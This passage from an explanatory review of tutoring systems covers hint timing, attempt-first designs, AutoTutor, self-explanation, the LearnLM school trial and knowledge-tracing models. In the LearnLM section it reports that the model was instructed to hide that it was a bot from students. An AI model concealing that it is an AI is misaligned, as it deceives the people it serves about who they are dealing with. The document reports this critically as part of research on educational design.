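These students got more hints as well as better-timed ones, averaging 34 each, compared with 14 in the other group. To see whether the number of hints explained the result, Maniktala and colleagues looked at earlier semesters in which some students had received frequent hints at random moments. Students who got more of these random hints took longer on the final test. This suggests that timing mattered, but a direct test would give two groups the same number of hints, one at predicted moments and the other at random.

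Another weakness of the predictor is that a step a student takes from a hint looks efficient even if the student could not have found it alone. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022), a follow-up with the same tutor, suggests that the predictor may have expected efficient steps too often once students were using hints, so its new version takes hint use into account. An assistant that judges students' skill from work it has helped with would face the same problem.

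### Assistants that wait for a question

In an ordinary chat, all of a general assistant's help is on demand, since it waits for the user's message and then answers at once. That help is also easier to abuse than the Geometry Tutor's, because one message can replace several clicks on every step.

Help avoidance is harder for an assistant to deal with. The Geometry Tutor recorded every error, so researchers could see that a student had failed three times without asking for a hint. An assistant has no record of a student who struggles on paper and never opens it.

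Predicting need would be difficult even if the assistant could see the student's work. Maniktala and colleagues had records from 796 students on 35 problems. When a student's partial proof matched one in the records, their predictor was fairly good at identifying which steps would need help. When there was no match, it had to rely on signs such as the time spent and the number of clicks. It could still catch about 90 percent of the steps that needed help, but only by raising many false alarms. Given one step that needed help and one that did not, it would rank the first as more likely to need help only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

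A general assistant usually has no such records for the problem a student is working on. A language model might be able to tell from the student's work that they are stuck, but the logic experiment is not evidence that it can.

Making help available doesn't by itself produce learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on proofs in which 75 students, chosen at random, got access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. At least 59 of the 75 used it. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.6 points higher than the other group's, after adjustment for earlier homework. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the other group 71.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

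Learners who choose to ask for help may still benefit from it. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) reports small gains from feedback that learners could request, and the size of the gains depended on their tendency to seek support. The analysis adjusted for some differences between those who asked and those who didn't, but probably not all.

The fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues show how hard it is to interpret voluntary use. In the second experiment, 37 people had access to the assistant but reported never using it. After losing access, they solved 89 percent of the final problems, more than any other group.

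| How participants used the assistant | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarifications | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 89% | 7% |
| Had no assistant | 77% | 7% |

The people who ignored the assistant did no worse than those who used it for hints, which suggests that avoiding help is not always a mistake. But they were probably better at fractions to begin with. The groups' scores on an earlier test did not differ reliably, but that test had only three easy problems and could not have distinguished good learners from very good ones. Those who asked for answers also gave up most often on the final problems, but they too had chosen how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have been the cause.

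### Requiring an attempt first

An assistant can ask what the student has tried without having to predict anything. It can require an attempt and then help freely. Unlike with a ladder of hints, it can give a full explanation as soon as the student has tried.

*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested such a delay in an online graduate data science course. The experiment ran in September 2023 with 97 students and used GPT-4. Each student compared a correct program with a faulty one and wrote a hint for whoever wrote the faulty one. One group worked alone, a second could open an AI-written hint at any time, and a third wrote a hint first, then saw the AI's version and revised their own.

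Students who revised their own hints produced the best ones. Of their hints, 12.5 percent failed to identify any mistake in the program, compared with 25 percent for students with on-demand AI help throughout and about 45 percent for students who worked alone. Overall, the revised hints were reliably better than those of students who worked alone, but not reliably better than those of students with on-demand AI help.

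This measures what students could do with the AI's hint in front of them. They also took longer, with a median of 28 minutes in the first week compared with 11 or 12 in the other groups. About 39 percent of them made some changes for the worse after seeing the hint, such as giving away the solution.

The evidence on learning is much weaker. Many students skipped the final test because a misprint in the syllabus made it seem optional. Singh and colleagues compared 55 students with similar pretest scores. The students who worked alone and those who got AI help after an attempt both averaged 5.7 out of 10, while those with AI on demand averaged 4.8. With only 15 to 20 students per group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Writing hints was also a small part of the course, so even a useful exercise might not have changed the scores much.

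*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Harsh Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence from a larger, preregistered experiment on high-school mathematics with 1,200 participants. Some had to attempt each practice problem before seeing the correct answer, while others saw the answer first. Within each group, some participants saw only the answer and others also got an explanation written by a language model. Everyone then took a test of similar problems without help.

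Explanations improved test scores compared with answers alone, and the benefit was largest for people who had tried the problem first. Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, describes the advantage of trying first as "substantial". The researchers randomly assigned who tried first, so this is better evidence than the log studies. But participants had to follow the order they were given, whereas a student at home who doesn't want to try first can type nonsense or open another assistant.

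The ten-minute reading rule in Fischer and colleagues' Berlin study made students wait for the AI tutor but did not make them try a problem. Trying a problem may help because it shows students what they can't do, so they know what to look for in the explanation.

Trying a problem before getting help may matter less outside mathematics. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 American adults practiced judging health claims with an AI that either gave its answer first or presented the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI answers, and the evidence-first group had no detectable advantage. The two versions also differed in whether people committed to a judgment, whether they could revise it and whether they got feedback, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of trying first.

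Some students can't make a useful attempt because they don't know where to start. Kumar and colleagues found that explanations tended to help even people who read them before trying a problem. An assistant could therefore ask for an attempt by default. If a student can't make one, it could explain the method and then have the student try the next problem alone.

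## Tutoring by conversation and asking for explanations

When a student's attempt is partly wrong, a tutor can explain what is missing or ask questions until the student supplies it. Most of the systems described so far could read only equations, code and menu choices, so they could rarely use the second approach. In the late 1990s, a few research groups began building tutors that read typed sentences. These tutors are the closest predecessors of today's chat assistants, and their builders tested whether students learn more from a conversation than from reading an explanation.

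### How AutoTutor worked

AutoTutor, from the University of Memphis, asks questions that take a few sentences to answer. For example, it asks students which vehicle is subject to the greater force when a light car and a massive truck collide, and which one's motion changes more.

VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007), in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, list three "expectations", or points that a complete answer should contain: the two forces are equal in size, they act in opposite directions, and the same force accelerates a lighter object more. They also list five likely misconceptions, such as the belief that a lighter object exerts less force.

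AutoTutor compares the student's text with each expectation by a statistical method called latent semantic analysis. The method converts a text into a list of numbers based on the words it contains, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The program treats two lists as arrows, **a** and **b**, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

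The result is near 1 when the texts have much the same content and near 0 when they have little in common. If it is above a set threshold, AutoTutor counts the expectation as covered.

The tutor then tries to get the student to supply what is missing. It might give a hint, such as asking how the two forces in a collision compare, or a prompt that needs only a word or two, such as "The forces are equal in size but opposite in what?" If the student still doesn't make the point, AutoTutor states it and moves on. When the student's words resemble a misconception, it asks a question to check and then corrects the mistake. Once the student or the tutor has stated every expectation, the student writes a full answer and reads an ideal one.

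This is a sequence of hints given as a conversation, in which the tutor finally states the point instead of giving a bottom-out hint. Even a student who contributes nothing hears every point, and the conversation always ends.

The matching had an obvious weakness because latent semantic analysis ignores word order. "The truck exerts more force than the car" and "the car exerts more force than the truck" contain the same words, so the method can't distinguish them. As a precaution, AutoTutor finished each problem by asking about one of the misconceptions, chosen at random.

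In two studies of computer literacy, students who used AutoTutor scored 0.28 and 0.23 standard deviations higher than students who read a textbook on questions that required deep understanding. In physics, the advantage was 1.02 standard deviations. But the physics textbook was a very weak comparison, since students who read it did no better on the test than students who got no instruction. They also spent only about 80 minutes reading, while the AutoTutor students worked for about 126.

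### Conversation against reading

The physics textbook differed from AutoTutor in more than format. It mostly introduced general concepts, whereas AutoTutor and the test applied them to problems. The textbook's readers also never had to answer a question.

To make a fairer comparison, VanLehn and colleagues took the dialogues of a second computer tutor, Why2-Atlas, which led students through a planned series of questions, and rewrote them as short lessons. Where the tutor would have asked which way gravity pulls on a pumpkin, students read that it pulls downward. Students in the reading group answered a physics question, read the lessons, revised their answer and saw the same ideal answer as everyone else. The tutored groups followed the same steps but had a conversation instead of reading the lessons.

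The first experiment compared reading the lessons with working with one of the two computer tutors or with a human tutor who typed messages. The 86 students who finished had all studied some college physics. All four groups improved by about the same amount. On the multiple-choice test, the readers averaged 79 percent and the tutored groups between 76 and 78 percent, adjusted for earlier scores. The readers needed about an hour. Students with a human tutor worked for two hours, not counting time waiting for replies, and those with a computer tutor worked for about three.

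The researchers suspected their tests had missed something, so they compared AutoTutor with the lessons again, adding harder problems and a test a week later. AutoTutor's students scored higher on 14 of 17 measures, but none of the individual differences was reliable.

The result changed when students who had never taken college physics studied the same material.

| Students | Material written for | Experiments | Result |
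|---|---|---|---|
| Had taken college physics | Students like them | 1 and 3 | No reliable difference |
| Beginners | Students who had taken college physics | 4 | Human tutors beat the lessons |
| Beginners | The same students, but with fewer problems | 5 | No overall difference; spoken human tutoring helped the weaker half |
| Beginners | Beginners | 6 and 7 | Almost no difference |

In the fourth experiment, students who spoke with a human tutor scored 1.64 standard deviations higher than students who read, and students who typed to a tutor scored 0.80 higher. The groups had only 14 to 20 students each, and the spoken sessions took about twice as long as reading, but both differences were reliable. In the last two experiments, VanLehn and colleagues rewrote the material for beginners and taught the prerequisites first. Conversation then had almost no advantage, even over a version in which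 students read without answering any questions.

VanLehn and colleagues explain this pattern with the "zone of proximal development", the range of work that a student can do with help but not alone. A beginner can't follow a text written for someone with a year of physics, but can follow the same ideas with a tutor's help. When students can already follow the text alone, a tutor has little to add. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and did not separately measure what each group could do alone.

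Only human tutors produced the large gains. The computer tutors reliably beat the matched lessons only once, when students using Why2-Atlas scored higher on a fill-in-the-blank test, one of three tests in the final experiments. Human tutors may have done better because they could supply background that the lessons took for granted, such as analyzing horizontal and vertical motion separately. VanLehn and colleagues also suggest that students paid closer attention to human tutors because they didn't want to offend them by ignoring their questions.

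The first of these explanations matters for general assistants. A textbook can't adjust to a reader who has never heard of vertical motion, but an assistant can rewrite its explanation for a beginner in seconds. If it gets the level right, the reader may learn as much from the explanation as from a long series of questions, and in much less time. The assistant does have to find out what the reader already knows, but one or two questions at the start may be enough.

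### Having students explain their own steps

A tutor can also ask students to explain work they have already done. Researchers use the term self-explanation for a learner's own account of why a step or example is right. A student who guessed a missing angle from the diagram can't explain why the answer is right, so asking may expose a gap in understanding that a correct answer would hide.

LearnLab's *Visual-Verbal Learning (Aleven & Butcher Project)* describes how the Geometry Tutor asked for explanations. After getting a step right, the student had to choose from a glossary the rule that justified it. Suppose two angles form a straight line and one measures 130 degrees. A student who enters 50 degrees for the other then has to select the rule that such angles add up to 180 degrees.

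*An Effective Metacognitive Strategy* (Aleven and Koedinger, 2002) reports two classroom experiments on this feature. Students who explained their steps understood the material better and did better on transfer problems than students who used the tutor only to solve problems. This is perhaps surprising, because they explained each step by picking a rule from a menu, which takes much less thought than composing a sentence.

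The menu did have one great advantage because the tutor could check the choice. In a pilot where students instead typed explanations in their own words and got no feedback, fewer than 10 percent of the explanations were even reasonable attempts. Most students evidently won't put much effort into an explanation if nothing happens when it is bad.

In 2004, Aleven and colleagues compared the menu with a tutor that had students type explanations and gave them hints and advice until they wrote an acceptable one. VanLehn and colleagues report that the two groups did equally well at finding answers and at judging whether a diagram contained enough information. Students who had typed were better at writing out justifications, which only they had practiced. That benefit matters if the goal is for students to write mathematical arguments, but a menu seems to work as well if they only need to understand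 and use the rules.

Feedback may not always be essential. In *The Role of Why Questions in Effective Human Tutoring*, Rosé, Bhembe and colleagues mention a system that drew out useful self-explanations without understanding them. They also found that students who wrote longer messages to a human tutor tended to learn more, though these students may have been more motivated or better at writing fluently.

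Explaining also takes time that students could spend on practice. In studies by Matthews and Rittle-Johnson and by McEldoon and colleagues, the advantage of self-explanation disappeared when the comparison group used the same amount of time to solve more problems. The students who explained got no feedback on the quality of their explanations, so a tutor that gives such feedback might do better. The benefit may also depend on the subject. In one experiment on English grammar for second-language learners, students who explained their answers learned no more than students who only practiced. A geometry student can use a rule to work out new cases, but someone choosing between "a" and "the" may learn more from many examples.

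### The LearnLM trial in British schools

In spring 2025, Google and Eedi tested LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, in ordinary mathematics lessons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, published that December, reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions, and the platform intervened when a student got the first question of a unit wrong.

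The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a static hint, a message written in advance for the wrong answer they had chosen. The other 74 got a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM. LearnLM's instructions told it to ask short questions, one at a time, and never give the answer. The instructions also included the correct solution and an explanation of the student's misconception.

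Qualified teachers checked LearnLM's messages before students saw them. They sent 74 percent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and the median change to the rest was 59 characters, or about ten words. A later review found five factual errors and no harmful messages.

The table gives the share of students who answered correctly, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| | Static hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a teacher |
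|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after getting help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row shows how well students corrected a mistake they had just discussed. Students did far better after either kind of chat than after a static hint. But the chat may have led them directly to one of the four options, so they could have answered correctly without learning anything lasting. The next unit is a better test because students had to answer a new question on a different topic without help. There, the human tutors' lead over static hints fell from 26 percentage points to about 5, and LearnLM's fell from 28 to 10.

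Even results on the next unit are weak evidence of lasting learning, because the analysis included them only if the student attempted the unit on the same day. The trial had no delayed test and no final exam. It also measured the effect of one conversation at a time, so it can't show what happens to students who learn with LearnLM for months.

The comparison with static hints has another weakness. Students who canceled a chat before the tutor's first message got a static hint instead, and the researchers counted these cases with the static hints, although the students had not been assigned static hints. If students who canceled were less interested in learning, this would make chat look somewhat better than it was. Adjusting for earlier performance may have removed only part of this bias.

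The comparison between LearnLM and the human tutors is cleaner, because students didn't know which kind of chat they would get. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead on the next unit could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval ran from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favor to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. So the trial gives good evidence that a supervised model can do about as well as a human tutor in chat, and weaker evidence that it can do better. The trial doesn't show how LearnLM would have done alone, because teachers changed about a quarter of its messages.

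Their most common reason was pacing, which accounted for 44 percent of the changes. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had found the answer, and the teachers let the student move on. All five teachers the researchers interviewed raised this problem, although they also praised the quality of the questions. One recalled students responding, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

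### What language models gain and lose

Language models remove the main limitation of AutoTutor and Why2-Atlas, which was their poor understanding of what students wrote. In one exchange, Why2-Atlas asked how the sizes of two forces compared, and the student replied that they had the same magnitude but opposite directions. The program recognized "same", ignored the rest, and next asked about the directions. Students sometimes noticed such lapses and stopped giving full answers. A language model can follow the whole sentence, including an unusual but correct argument that no script covered.

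The scripts also took a long time to write. *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan, 2024) cites an estimate of more than 100 hours of expert work for each hour of tutoring. A general assistant can hold a conversation about almost any topic without a script.

But the script also specified which points to cover, when to stop asking and when to give the answer. A language model with only a general instruction to tutor has to decide all this as it goes along. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues show how this could go wrong with GPT-4. In one problem, a boy wins 49 tickets at an arcade, spends 25 and wins 6 more, and the student has to find how many he has. GPT-4 ended up asking the student to subtract tickets one at a time, and after 29 messages the student still didn't have the answer. The researchers also describe the opposite failure, in which the model reveals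 the answer to the student.

Their own system, MWPTutor, returned to a script. A language model first broke the problem into steps. For each step, the tutor said what to calculate, then gave the calculation, and finally gave the result, moving on as soon as the student got it. Software checked the model's messages, for example that the final one contained the right number. With MWPTutor, the student reached the answer to the ticket problem in six messages. But that result comes from a single pair of conversations, and the larger comparison used a simulated student, so neither shows that real students learned more.

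Models now rarely lose track of simple arithmetic. LearnLM, which was given the solution, made only five factual errors in the 2025 trial, and models have improved further since. They still circle, though less severely, by continuing to ask questions after the student has understood. Leaked solutions are also harder to spot than before. Pisan found that a model that no longer writes the solution may still give it away by naming the exact mistake.

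A general assistant could borrow AutoTutor's basic method without its scripts. Before asking questions, it could list the points a good answer needs, then track which ones the student has made and state any still missing after a few tries. This would give the conversation a definite end. The method would work best in subjects where the points are not in dispute. The LearnLM researchers caution that their results come from questions with exact answers and known misconceptions, and that these results offer little evidence about history or literature.

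Vanacore and colleagues recommend combining language models with proven parts of the older systems, but note that researchers have run very few thorough trials of conversational tutors.

### When to answer with a question

Experiments give only limited support to the view that a good AI tutor should answer every request with a question, in the style of Socrates. In 2001, Chi and colleagues trained human tutors to prompt students instead of explaining. The students then did most of the talking but learned no more than students whose tutors taught in their usual way. In the same year, Rosé and colleagues compared a Socratic style with a more direct one in lessons on electricity. The Socratic students learned slightly more, but with only 20 students in the study, the difference was not reliable.

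An older experiment suggests a better rule, which is to choose between asking and telling based on how the student has just done. In 1978, Wood, Wood and Middleton had a tutor teach preschool children to put together a complicated block structure. With some children, the tutor offered less help after each success and took more control after each failure. These children later did better than those whose tutor followed a fixed approach, such as demonstrating the whole procedure. Swanson got a similar result in 1992 when comparing this kind of tutoring with lecturing for college students learning about lenses. The successful tutors in both studies used a mix of questions and direct instruction.

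According to Vanacore and colleagues, expert human tutors work in much the same way. They start with indirect cues, but when a student gets stuck they explain, demonstrate, or take over the part that is too hard. An assistant that replies to a stuck student with another question leaves out this help. That is a problem because a student who doesn't know what a force is can't discover Newton's third law by being asked about it.

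A question is useful only if the student makes a real attempt to answer it, and in the pilot with typed explanations, few students did so when nobody checked. An assistant that asks "Can you explain why?" and then says "Great!" to any reply would probably get the same poor explanations. Unlike the pilot version, a language model can read the reply and point out what is missing. An assistant should ask for explanations only if it will do this.

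Students may also try harder for a person. LearnLM was instructed to hide that it was a bot, and the chat looked the same whether or not a model was drafting the messages. The researchers told students beforehand that tutors might use AI, but a student could reasonably have believed that a person was asking the questions. A teacher was also reading the replies. Vanacore and colleagues point out that students may respond differently to the same words if they come from a machine. Students may therefore put less effort into answering the same questions from a general assistant that is open about being an AI.

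All this suggests that an assistant should ask fewer questions and respond more fully to the replies. If a beginner asks why the car in a collision is thrown back harder than the truck, the assistant could give a short explanation at that level, then ask what would happen if the truck hit a bicycle instead. It should respond to the learner's reasoning as well as the answer. If the reasoning is right, the assistant doesn't need to ask another question.

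## Estimating what the learner knows

To explain something at the right level, a tutor has to know what the student has already learned. Human tutors usually pick this up from the conversation. A Cognitive Tutor uses knowledge tracing, the method behind the skill bars described earlier, to keep a running estimate of whether the student has learned each knowledge component.

### How the estimate changes

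Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, describe the version in the Cognitive Tutors. It assumes that a student either knows a component or doesn't. A student who knows it may still slip, and one who doesn't may guess correctly. The tutor therefore needs four probabilities for each component:

- L, the probability that the student already knows it
- t, the probability that a student who doesn't know it will learn it at any one attempt
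- g, the probability that a student who doesn't know it will guess correctly
- s, the probability that a student who knows it will slip

A correct step could come from a student who knew the component and didn't slip, which has probability L(1 − s), or from one who guessed, which has probability (1 − L)g. Bayes' rule gives the share that comes from knowing:

after a correct step: L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

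after an error: Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

Tutors commonly treat a request for a hint as an error, because the student hasn't shown that they can do the step alone. The result is called the posterior. The student may also have learned something from the attempt, so the tutor adds that chance:

new estimate = posterior + (1 − posterior) × t

Suppose L is 0.3, t is 0.1, g is 0.2 and s is 0.1. The table shows how the estimate changes when a student gets three steps right, and how it would have changed if the second step had been wrong.

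| Attempt | Estimate before | Posterior | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, correct | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Second step, correct | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Third step, correct | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Second step, wrong instead | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

After three correct steps, the estimate passes the mastery threshold of 0.95. But one error after the first correct step returns it to its starting value. With these numbers, a correct step multiplies the odds that the student knows the component by (1 − s)/g, or 4.5, while an error divides them by (1 − g)/s, or 8.

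Copied answers corrupt the estimate. A student who copies will be right whether or not they know the component, so the step is no evidence either way and the posterior should stay at 0.30. A tutor that can't detect the copying still multiplies the odds by the same 4.5. After three copied answers the estimate reaches 0.98, and the tutor stops setting practice on a component the student may never have learned. A later error on that component would lower the estimate only to 0.89, and a second would lower it to 0.55.

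Developers get the four starting values for each component by fitting the model to earlier students' records. The LISP tutor then adjusted these values to each new student's error rate. The model has no term for forgetting, so an estimate stays the same however long the student is away.

### Practice until mastery

Corbett and colleagues report an experiment in which 25 students worked through five sections of the LISP tutor's course. Each section began with a few required problems, 38 in all. The tutor then set extra problems, an average of 29 more, until its estimate for every rule in the section reached 0.95. Of these students, 56 percent scored at least 90 percent on the test, compared with 24 percent of a second group of 21 students who did only the required problems.

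The first group solved about three-quarters more problems than the second, so the experiment shows that the extra practice helped, but not that the tutor was good at choosing who needed it. To test that, researchers could give both groups the same number of extra problems, chosen by the estimates for one group and at random for the other.

The estimates were also somewhat too high. On three tests, the model predicted average scores of 94, 89 and 86 percent, but the students averaged 88, 81 and 81. The model was poor at predicting which students would do best on the easy first test (a correlation of 0.24) but fairly good on the third (0.66).

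Two follow-up studies examined why some students scored lower than predicted. These students had spent longer on the test than the others, so they hadn't stopped trying. Forgetting didn't explain the gap either, because it was no larger for material they had studied earlier. Corbett and colleagues conclude that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For example, the screen showed a checkmark next to each skill a student had mastered, so the student could guess that the next answer would involve an unchecked skill.

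Students who knew few of the underlying facts, such as what each LISP function does, were the most likely to do worse than predicted (a correlation of −0.63). The researchers therefore built a version of the tutor that gave feedback on those facts during practice. Students needed about 39 problems to meet the tutor's criterion for mastery with either version, but on the test those who had used the new version averaged 96 percent and the others 86 percent.

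### Students who never reach the threshold

College students could use the LISP tutor for as long as they needed, but high-school students had only about 25 to 45 hours a year with the mathematics tutors. Each section therefore had a maximum number of problems. The tutors moved students on when they reached it, whether or not they had mastered the skills. At the researchers' main school in Pittsburgh, an average of only 18 percent of students mastered every skill in a section.

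More time would have helped some of the others, but probably not all. In 2013, Joseph Beck and Yue Gong introduced the term "wheel-spinning" for students who keep practicing a skill without mastering it. In data from ASSISTments and a Cognitive Tutor, they found that students who didn't master a skill fairly quickly would probably never master it.

Knowledge tracing can measure such a student's lack of progress but can't explain it. With the numbers in the example above, the estimate for a student who alternates between right and wrong steps will keep swinging between about 0.69 and 0.30. The model assumes that every student has the same 10 percent chance of learning at each attempt. At that rate, only 12 percent of students who started without the skill would still lack it after 20 attempts. But a student who lacks some earlier piece of knowledge may have almost no chance of learning from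 the next ten problems.

A tutor that requires mastery therefore needs a point at which it stops setting similar problems and does something else, such as teaching a prerequisite, showing a worked example or alerting a teacher. The experiment with feedback on LISP facts supports this approach, since the feedback improved learning without adding practice. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a more recent attempt, in which researchers from the University of Toronto and the Wharton School added an AI tutor called Numi to mastery-based math practice. Without Numi, students who made a mistake could see a worked solution, which they could easily skim. The researchers think Numi helped because it took students through their own mistakes.

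### Showing students their estimates

A tutor that shows students its estimates has an open learner model. One example is the Skill Meter, the set of skill bars in the Cognitive Tutors. The social psychologist Janet Schofield, who observed a Pittsburgh mathematics class, saw students compete to fill their bars and be first to have every skill checked off. Students often arrived early and kept working after the bell.

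The evidence that the bars help students learn is mixed. Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven ran two classroom experiments, published in 2017, with 302 seventh and eighth graders who were learning to solve equations. In the smaller experiment, students learned more with an open learner model that also had them assess their own skills. In the larger one, it helped only when students had some choice over which problems they did next. That makes sense, because a student who can't choose the next problem has little use for knowing which skill is weak.

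An open learner model could also help a general assistant correct its mistakes about what a user knows. If the assistant tells a user that it assumes they can factor a quadratic, the user can say that they can't. People are often poor judges of their own knowledge, as earlier sections described, so an assistant shouldn't accept every claim of mastery, but it should usually believe a learner who says a topic is new to them.

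### Newer models and how well they predict

In 2009, Philip Pavlik, Hao Cen and Kenneth Koedinger published an alternative called performance factors analysis. It counts a student's earlier successes and failures on a component and combines them in a score:

m = β + γ × successes + ρ × failures

The number β reflects how easy the component is, while γ and ρ reflect how much students tend to improve after a success or a failure. The probability of a correct answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If β is −1, γ is 0.4 and ρ is 0.1, a student with three successes and one failure has a score m of 0.3, which gives a probability of 57 percent. When a step needs several components, which standard knowledge tracing handles poorly, the model adds up their scores. But performance factors analysis doesn't account for the order of the attempts, so three failures followed by three successes count the same as the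 reverse. In tests, it has predicted students' answers about as well as knowledge tracing or slightly better.

Deep knowledge tracing, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the formulas with a neural network. The network is trained on thousands of students' answers to predict a student's next answer from all their previous ones. It can learn, for instance, that success on one skill predicts success on another.

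Researchers usually compare these models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for their network on data from ASSISTments, compared with 0.69 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. Other researchers later found that duplicated records in the data had inflated the network's score. In 2016, Mohammad Khajah, Robert Lindsey and Michael Mozer showed that Bayesian knowledge tracing predicted about as well as the network once they had added forgetting, differences in ability and a way to discover skills from the data.

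Even good models are often wrong. In a 2026 comparison on data from Eedi, the learning platform in the LearnLM trial, the best model predicted correctly about 73 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for a baseline that ignored the individual student. These figures don't show whether students learned more. A more accurate model helps a student only if it leads the tutor to do something different, and the comparison didn't test that.

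### What the estimates take for granted

All of these models need someone to label each step with the skill it requires, and a wrong label can mislead the tutor. In one algebra lesson, students had to put a given time into a quadratic formula to find an object's height twice in each problem. Corbett and colleagues first treated both steps as the same skill and estimated that students had a 44 percent chance of learning it at each attempt. But students made fewer errors the second time in each problem because they could repeat what they had just done. When the researchers looked only at the first attempt in each problem, the estimate fell to 22 percent.

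Knowledge tracing also needs several comparable attempts. A general assistant may see a student do one problem on fractions, ask about a poem and then not return for a week. Even within a single tutoring chat, the questions may get harder as the student improves. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) gives an example in which a student with a fairly high estimate of 0.64 gets the next question wrong because its difficulty has risen from 0.62 to 0.72. A model that ignores difficulty would wrongly lower its estimate of the student's knowledge.

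The attempts must also come from one person working alone. In the high-school computer labs, students at neighboring machines helped each other. Corbett and colleagues say this could be good for learning but made the estimates less valid. The problem is worse at home, where a parent or sibling may use the same account and a student can get the answer from another assistant. An assistant's own hints also distort the evidence, as they did for the logic tutor's predictor.

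### Can a language model judge what a student knows?

A language model might avoid some of these requirements. It can read a student's explanation as well as the answer, and it doesn't need an expert to label every step. Researchers have tested language models' judgments of what students know in several ways, but most of the tests used records of answers instead of conversations.

Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on Eedi's data in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*. Most of them work for Eedi, and one of the three knowledge-tracing models was their own. Each model used at least ten of a student's earlier answers to predict whether the next would be correct. The test covered 64,000 answers from 1,600 students.

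| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Three knowledge-tracing models | 71.8% to 72.8% |
| Llama 1B, after training on students' answers | 71.0% |
| Baseline that ignores the individual student | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% |

None of the language models beat the baseline without special training. The knowledge-tracing models had learned from the answers of 12,800 other students to the same questions, while the prompted language models had not. A very small language model trained on those answers came within two percentage points of the best result, so the knowledge-tracing models' advantage may have come mostly from the data. A general assistant seldom has such data on the problem in front of it, so the results without training better match its situation.

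In *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in records from ASSISTments. Deep knowledge tracing had an AUC of 0.83. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, had an AUC of 0.69 before training on students' answers and 0.77 after. Before training, it predicted success so often that it caught only 20 percent of the wrong answers, so a tutor relying on it would have missed most of the students who were about to have trouble.

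Hooshyar and colleagues also checked whether each model's estimate of a skill rose after a correct answer and fell after an error. The untrained language model's estimate moved in the wrong direction about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Deep knowledge tracing, which the researchers present as the stable alternative, still moved in the wrong direction 41 percent of the time. The simple formula in the example above always raises the estimate after a correct step if the estimate starts below the threshold. A tutor that shows students its estimates may do better with this formula, since an estimate that falls after a right answer would be hard to explain.

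Both studies tested small, cheap models, and Hooshyar and colleagues gave theirs only each question's number and the name of the skill it tested. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, especially if they could read the questions. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset for testing this ability, points out that finding the right answer is a different task from predicting what a particular student will answer. Most records of students' work leave out the wording of the questions, which has held back research on predicting students' answers.

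Fewer studies have tested estimates based on conversation. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) tested how well seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could estimate what a company's employees knew from their workplace messages on Slack. It compared the estimates with 27 employees' self-ratings. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 percentage points on average. Having more messages from a person barely improved the estimates, perhaps because people at work seldom write about the limits of their knowledge. Self-ratings are unreliable, so some of the error may have come from the employees' ratings. A tutoring chat should reveal more, since the tutor can ask the student to do something.

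An estimate of a student's knowledge is also useless if it doesn't affect the reply. Hooshyar and colleagues describe a study by Borchers and Shou that tested three language models, including GPT-4o, on 75 situations from an intelligent tutoring system. Each prompt included the problem, the student's correct and incorrect steps, the skills involved and the system's hints. The researchers removed one piece of information at a time and checked whether the models' replies changed. The replies changed detectably only when the researchers removed the student's incorrect steps.

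In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) looked at 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that few covered the whole process, from estimating what the student knows to measuring the result of the teaching. In 20 of the studies, the tutor built an explicit estimate of the student's knowledge or state, and in 14 of those it used the estimate to choose what to do next. Only nine also had a definite teaching strategy and measured a result, such as how well the student did on a later task.

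### Combining the two methods

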